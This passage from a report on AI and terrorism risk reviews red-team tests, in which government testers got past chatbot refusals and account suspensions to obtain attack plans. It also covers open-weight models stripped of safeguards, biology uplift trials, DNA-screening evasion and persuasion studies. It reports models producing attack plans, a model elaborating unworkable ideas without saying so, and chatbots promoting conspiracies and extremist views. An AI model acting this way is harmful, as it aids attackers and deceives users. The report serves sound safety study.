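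Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning several other weapons, including knives. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. His team also sent versions of the same request that differed only in the reason given. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user openly wished to cause harm, and with up to 42% of the other versions.

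These averages don't describe a typical chatbot. The 27 models included two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had already removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If nearly all their replies were usable and every model received the same number of prompts, about 28% of the other 25 models' replies were usable. On similar assumptions, the two models account for about 7 percentage points of the 17% compliance rate for openly harmful requests. The averages also give a little-used open model the same weight as ChatGPT.

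Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. This suggests that an open-weight model with its safeguards intact can refuse as reliably as a closed one. Small differences in rank mean little, because with 90 responses per model, chance could move a refusal rate by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

### When testers persist

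A person who wants to attack someone may not stop at the first refusal. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran longer tests without telling the companies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), staff chose the four most-used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. The aim was to kill many people with a homemade bomb in one scenario and to cause economic damage by attacking the electrical grid in the other.

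All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved a vehicle bomb, and the other two were attacks on the grid, one by drone and one with firearms. Each plan named a major American city and specific targets there. Two also gave an exact date and time for the attack, and a third suggested a season. GAO withheld its prompts and the technical details, and it labelled the platforms A to D so that readers can't tell which produced which plan.

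In every test, the platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO's testers got past these safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO and one of the companies discussed the more than 300 prompts the testers had submitted. The company said that about a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that his team had still got the information it wanted.

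Both descriptions can be accurate, because a tester may need only a few useful replies out of hundreds, and replies that look harmless one at a time may add up to a plan. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse every version of a request and a company may close the account, but a determined user can still get through when the refusal rate is high.

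GAO ran the test only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Four successes in four attempts show that each platform could fail, but not that such attempts always succeed, because a success rate of only about 50% could produce the same result by luck. The results also provide no basis for ranking the platforms, which were not all tested with the same scenario. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to GAO's comparison between models.

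GAO's testers knew established ways around safeguards, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with a user's experience. A novice might take longer or give up. But skill can't fully explain why safeguards fail, since Tech Against Terrorism obtained usable help with single questions. Hadley calls all his figures lower bounds for that reason. This is fair in that a persistent user could get more help, but someone using one of the better-protected chatbots would have met more refusals than his averages suggest.

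### From an answer to an attack

A chatbot's answer can help an attacker only if it is correct and the attacker can act on it. All three tests measured whether chatbots would answer, and GAO did the most to check whether the answers were right. Its staff did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Walsh told FedScoop that the experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. GAO worked with the experts to decide which parts of the plans it could check safely.

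The plans also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan misplaced roads and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice such errors, but could also be caught while there.

GAO concluded that its testers could have caused "grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans. But the tests didn't require anyone to carry out a plan, and an expert's opinion that a design would work doesn't show that a novice could build it. The grid scenario may demand less skill, but people had attacked American substations with guns before chatbots existed, so planning such an attack is not a new ability.

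It is also unclear how much worse the testers would have done with a search engine. GAO says that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved is GAO's judgement, since it did not have a second team plan the same attacks without AI. Faster preparation could matter because it gives friends and police less time to notice leakage, though it matters less to a patient planner like Breivik.

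Tech Against Terrorism did compare its results with web searches. It ran automated searches on the same requests, compiled what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information. Nine of them gave accurate instructions that someone could have acted on.

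This makes it harder to dismiss the answers as things anyone could have looked up. However, the team compared two sets of information, and a person who can't follow either will do no better with the more detailed one. Only a controlled trial could measure uplift in what people can do. A model also needed to give only one bad answer to be counted among the 15.

Hadley replies that many small pieces of help and encouragement over a long exchange are more likely to matter than one decisive answer, especially to people who radicalise alone. He says sceptics imagine a single answer that turns a harmless person into a bomber. Jaswant Singh Chail's messages with his Replika companion fit the pattern Hadley describes. But Hadley's benchmark can't test the idea, because each conversation ended after one answer.

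In March 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities. A covert test can't answer that question, however realistic its prompts are, because the people asking are investigators who don't have an attacker's grievance and don't have to find money, handle materials or hide their activity from family.

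### What the companies replied and what the testers wanted

The companies most often answered that the tests were out of date. Gizmodo reports that after CCDH published its results, Google and OpenAI said they already had newer models in place, while Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers around its product. All four companies in GAO's test said their products had improved since the spring.

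Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system. It said it uses several safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

The objection about older models is reasonable, since companies update these products every few months. Testers can easily check it by sending the same prompts to the new versions. A newer model may refuse more often and still be more dangerous when it does answer, because its answers are better informed and contain fewer mistakes. Hadley therefore wants testers to report separately how often a model helps and how good its help is.

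The testers had aims of their own, which probably influenced what they looked for but don't make the results false. CCDH believes that chatbots should refuse such requests outright. Tech Against Terrorism paid for its own benchmark and is offering to help developers add its list of misuses to their testing. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's investigation, wants Congress to act and plans hearings on AI when she becomes chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January.

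Tech Against Terrorism used only requests that it considered harmful, so a model that refused every question would have earned a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a chemistry student, a novelist or a police trainer. A benchmark that also included innocent questions on the same subjects would measure how much ordinary help a company gives up for each dangerous answer it prevents.

### Open-weight models as a separate driver

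A company can respond to a bad test result by changing its chatbot for everyone. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and Hadley says that removing such a model's safeguards isn't difficult or necessarily expensive. When his team tested the two models whose safeguards had been removed, anyone could download them from mainstream websites.

The developer of a closed model can even withdraw it entirely. Hadley gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, to which a company could cut off access after a government raised security concerns. A person who runs an open-weight model at home with its safeguards removed avoids that control, as well as refusals, account suspensions and human reviewers, which is why open-weight models are a separate risk driver.

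This limits what better safeguards on closed models can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these safeguards prevent 90 of 100 would-be attackers from getting help, but a third of those 90 can switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Forty of the 100 then get help, 10 from closed models and 30 from open ones. If the closed models became perfectly secure, about 33 would still get help. The size of this effect depends on how good the open models are and how many attackers would bother to switch.

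Hadley uses the work of Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin to argue that terrorists would use models stripped of their safeguards. He agrees with most of their case that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible and easy to use, but thinks a stripped model on private hardware fits this description almost perfectly. His argument is stronger for small models than for the most capable ones. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a person has at home, and removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. Someone could solve the hardware problem by offering a stripped large model as an online service, but its users would again depend on a company or person able to see their messages.

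The attackers in the best-known cases used commercial products such as ChatGPT. This suggests that many of them value convenience more than secrecy, though investigators are also more likely to discover chats that a company has stored. Researchers at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security, have found that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The researchers demonstrated such models to members of Congress in April 2026. This trend does not show how many people have used one to prepare an attack.

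Open-weight models are improving as well. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. British and American government testers had found that the hosted version completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step test of hacking ability, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways of breaking into software. The testers examined the model with its safety training intact, so their results don't show what a copy with that training removed would do.

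Hadley wants developers of open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards before a release and publish the results. He thinks a competent team could run such a test in a few weeks, but he knows of no major open-weight release for which the developer has published one. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. He also wants companies that rent out computing power to check customers who run models stripped of their safeguards at scale. He does not want to ban open-weight models, which let organisations keep their data private and let countries run AI under their own laws.

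## Controlled trials of AI help with laboratory and biology tasks

A controlled trial includes a comparison group without AI, which most of the covert tests lack. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the groups should differ in talent and effort only by chance, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

Most weapons-related trials are about biology. In 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated first on biological weapons because their consequences could be so severe. Biology is also better suited to experiments than explosives are, because novices can practise many of the relevant skills on a harmless virus.

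Developers used to cite a model's below-expert scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, as evidence that it was unlikely to be dangerous. That argument has mostly stopped working. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that models now approach full marks on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a novice using such a model still has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the correct procedure by hand.

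The first controlled studies tested plans on paper. In 2024 the research institute RAND had small teams plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year OpenAI ran a test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists who had GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students who had it, differences small enough to be due to chance. Such trials remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, which gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

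### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested novices in a laboratory. Its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants, or were short.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone from June to August, in 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

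Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three tasks formed the core of the workflow: growing cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

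| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core workflow, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core workflow, as experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core workflow, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core workflow, four with AI and five without, which is too few to measure AI's effect with any precision. If just three more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1%, and AI would have seemed to raise the chance of success by more than a third. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is therefore very wide, running from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference,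 a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 76% of the time, not that there is a 76% chance that AI is useless.

The researchers chose the trial's size expecting many more successes. At the success rate they saw, a trial this size would detect an improvement from about 7% to 12% only about a third of the time.

AI probably helped with cell culture. The difference between the groups had a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the P value was below 0.05. Because the trial tested several tasks, one result near the threshold could be luck. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. Those steps aren't independent, since someone who fails early misses the later ones, but a useless tool would be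 unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may not have helped at all, but they estimated about an 86% chance of some benefit. For the core workflow as a whole, the estimate was 1.3 times, which would raise the number of successes per 100 novices from seven to nine. In the formula for successful attacks, this is a modest rise in the share of attempts that succeed.

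Participants' reports suggest why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy AI users did no better at cell culture than light users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

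The trial may underestimate what a real attacker could do, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and become much better at using AI. It may also overestimate what an attacker could do, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and let people do them separately rather than as one continuous project. Most participants were undergraduates and half were in biological fields, so they were probably better prepared than most people with a grievance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

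### Better answers on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of nearly the same generation. The study came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its 57 novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest ones.

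The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was a little over three times as high, at about 17% compared with 5%, but most answers were still wrong even with AI.

Experts working without AI also took four of the eight benchmarks, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time. The comparison shows that AI can make up for a lack of knowledge on these questions, but not that the novices were competent virologists.

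AI working alone often did even better than novices using it. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%, so the novices could have improved their results by copying its answers. Most of them tried to check what the models told them, and they must sometimes have rejected correct advice. People who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher on these benchmarks, but in a laboratory, deferring to it would also lead them to follow bad advice.

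AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. All of them had been given the most relevant research paper, so part of AI's value may be in finding the right source. This result is less reliable because the instructions contained a mistake and the models sometimes refused to help.

The study also has weaknesses as a trial. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between AI and the internet alone, so much of the result depends on a few individuals. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate difficulty getting past safeguards. Some of them may have met few refusals because exam questions about biology don't sound like an attacker's requests.

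The laboratory and computer studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people answered questions correctly, while Active Site measured whether people made things that worked. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that can support. A correct answer completes a computer task, but in a laboratory someone then has to carry it out, often several times and over many days, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. As in the ten-step attack example, one or two very hard steps can keep the final success rate low.

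### Bad advice or clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a collaboration between SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from Active Site's trial. It presented evidence against a natural interpretation of the trial's result, that the hard steps were physical and good advice would have made little difference.

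They looked closely at the molecular cloning task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to work out at a computer which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main problem.

But many people had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what participants used in their final attempt and found that 33 had chosen the right pieces, and only 29 of those had also chosen the right method. The other 31 could not have succeeded, however skilful they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The success rate on the original count would have been 21%.

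If 41% of all 60 had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and cloning was only one of the three core tasks. Even so, wrong advice explains part of the null result. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI made their first requests sooner than the others but did not request the right things more often.

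Developers can correct bad advice by training a better model, which matters for forecasts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the advice participants received in 2025. The newer models also give much better answers to poorly written questions, which novices often ask. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect. It would also show whether people who now get past the planning stage fail at the next one.

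### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers were debating how much biological weapons depend on hands-on skill long before chatbots existed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known sceptical case in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Drawing mainly on the history of state weapons programmes, she argued that the important knowledge is held by experienced people who have worked together for years, and that it is hard to pass on through documents. If she is right, a chatbot trained on documents can't provide most of that knowledge, and a person working alone would find it especially hard to acquire.

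In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than people assume. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They mainly object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills, so they consider inexperience a poor safeguard.

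American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Amateurs have also set up laboratories at home. This is convincing evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. It is less convincing evidence that they can learn it alone, because most of these students have teachers, or at least teammates, who notice their mistakes. Someone preparing an attack in secret can't easily ask anyone to look at a failed experiment.

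Active Site's trial provides evidence for both sides. In support of Jia and colleagues, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only five of the 76 people in that group completed the core workflow in eight weeks, although they had a good laboratory and the tasks were simplified. Some of those failures were due to poor planning, as the reanalysis showed for the AI group, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the low completion rate.

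The two sides disagree mostly about how often dangerous work goes wrong in ways that need expert judgement, and whether AI can now supply that judgement. Two recent benchmarks address the second question. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents to choose the next step. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the scoring criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an equally sensible alternative would lose marks.

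OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI built them because tests made from published figures may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of everyday laboratory work. Novices need the most help with this kind of evidence.

For now, the need for hands-on skill looks like an obstacle, but a smaller and less permanent one than the main result of the 2025 trial suggested. People seem able to learn basic technique without AI, but fewer have good judgement, and current models provide it unreliably.

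### Results with newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models on a scale close to that of Active Site's trial. One of that trial's authors, writing for METR, explains why such trials are rare. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The author wants two such trials a year, each testing several models, to check whether faster tests are still reliable.

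The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from AI.

Available results with 2026 models come mostly from developers and mostly concern trained biologists writing plans. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

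The 12 people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. The best protocol still had two critical errors, so none would have worked as written, and Anthropic says even a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out. Groups this small give noisy results. In a previous trial with a slightly different schedule, people using the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than the Opus 4.6 group did in this one.

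In a second test of Mythos Preview, ten biologists tried to devise a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model elaborated on an idea without telling the user that it could never work.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, treats the model as possibly able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company calls this a cautious assumption because it finds it hard to be sure either way. Biology experts who tried the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, indicating that it saved them meaningful time. Its faults included scaling errors by factors of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried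 them forward.

This suggests an expert may gain more than a novice from the same answer, but one exercise in the same document suggests otherwise. Five teams, each with AI and a specialist in using it, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had them. With good support, general training may be enough to plan work outside one's field. However, every team member had a doctorate and every team had AI, so the exercise can't show what a complete novice would have done or how much AI added.

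Mythos 5.2, released in November, showed some further progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's finding that graders thought the submitted plans would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Experts still expected the plans to fail, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that had little to do with the problem.

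Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached its higher danger threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. But he complains that the company does not make clear what score would reach it, and he doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, similarly observes that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on human testers finding the model's judgement poor. Judgement is reasonable to test, but it is hard to score consistently, and the company is evaluating its own model.

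Most of these trials with human participants used versions of the models without safeguards, so the results don't show the help a member of the public would get. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

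### Between laboratory skill and a weapon

Active Site gave its participants a laboratory, equipment and all the necessary materials. An attacker would have to obtain these without arousing suspicion, which takes money and sometimes an affiliation with an institution. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that success in the trial does not show that a participant could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

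An attack would also require much more than making a small amount of a harmless virus. An attacker would need to produce enough of a dangerous agent, keep it effective and expose people to it, without being harmed themselves. None of the trials tested these abilities in practice. A contagious agent could make the last stages easier, because infected people would spread it.

Companies that make DNA to order can also help stop an attacker by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Anthropic tests whether its models can design sequences that would get past this screening. Mythos Preview could design sequences that passed or sequences that would have worked, but could not reliably design ones that did both, and it did worse than two earlier Claude models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning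 from researchers at several universities that current AI models can design sequences that escape screening software. Such models can't defeat a check on the customer's identity, but this helps only if the company performs one.

These barriers are much lower for someone who already works in a laboratory, as Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax case, did. A trained insider may also get more out of AI than a novice. The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 and associated with state actors also involved sophisticated users. The trials of biologists with doctorates come closest to testing such a person, but they assessed only written plans. A laboratory trial of experts would be harder to run than Active Site's trial was. METR's author expects recruitment to be more difficult, and a trial of novel research would have no established protocol against which to judge success.

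## Experiments on persuasion and radicalisation by chatbots

Laboratory trials measure whether AI makes people more capable, but the attacks at Windsor Castle and Tumbler Ridge raised the worry that talking to a chatbot can also strengthen a person's wish to hurt others. This could happen unintentionally, when an ordinary chatbot keeps agreeing with a troubled user. Someone could also build a chatbot to radicalise its users, or use AI to argue with thousands of strangers at once. Each of these would increase the number of people who intend an attack. The last two would also let one hostile person act through others without meeting them.

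Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but nearly always on subjects far removed from violence.

### One person arguing with thousands

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. AI moved their ratings about 13 points further than a chat on an unrelated subject did. By the same measure, ordinary people moved ratings 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

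The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People were very poor at detecting when a persuader had made things up, so a propagandist would lose little persuasive power by lying.

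The last experiment tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though giving away part of a small bonus costs very little.

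A canvasser holding 14-minute conversations could finish about 34 in eight hours, while software can hold thousands at once. AI therefore removes a labour shortage that has limited people acting alone. It also compares well with cheaper methods of mass persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

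But these effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The researchers also paid participants, whereas a lone propagandist would have to persuade strangers to hold long conversations without pay, probably more than once, on platforms that try to remove automated accounts.

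### Slow, hidden influence

Whoever controls an assistant that people already use has a ready audience. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball, so blatantly that people noticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler method. They built a full-featured chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

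In one group, the chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end. The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would mean shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

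This was partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics. But people whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities to raise the subject received over twice as many of the hidden arguments, and their views shifted no more than other people's. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up over time. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

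The experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence against the idea that someone could covertly change a population's views by slipping small remarks into everyday conversations, but it is weaker evidence about radicalisation. Their chatbot argued against what people believed, at most once per conversation, on a subject they seldom raised. A person fixated on violence raises the subject himself, perhaps every day, and an agreeable chatbot takes his side. The hidden campaign was weakened by a lack of opportunities to bring up the subject, and that limit would not apply to him.

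### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Some of the best-known experiments used persuasion to correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that, among people who believed a conspiracy theory, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced that belief by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review in which such conversations lowered belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

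*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when a chatbot had few facts to use. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat. The longer-term results were mixed. Two months later, people who had received the debunking chat in the Trump experiment were less likely than the comparison group to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. Those who had received it in the Kirk experiment were no less likely than the comparison group to believe conspiracy theories about a later attack on a church.

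Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The standard version had almost as large an effect in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. People also found the chatbot more collaborative when it was promoting the theory.

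Simply telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. A second conversation that corrected the falsehoods left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers provided that correction immediately in the study, and someone alone with a dishonest chatbot might never receive one.

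### A chatbot built to push an ideology

Those results suggest that a person who wants a chatbot to spread extremist claims needs little more than instructions and a model that will follow them. The closest existing example is Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network with many far-right users. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested Arya and nine mainstream systems for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. Two analysts posed as users interested in antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, who were merely curious, already convinced or thinking of acting. The analysts scored all 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

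Arya scored 4 or more on 162 of its 180 replies. Three-quarters of its replies actively encouraged the user's views or took them further, often by adding conspiracy theories the user had not mentioned. The rate was highest, at 97%, when the analysts pretended to be merely curious. Even so, Arya argued against violence and recommended legal means. Its app became available in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026.

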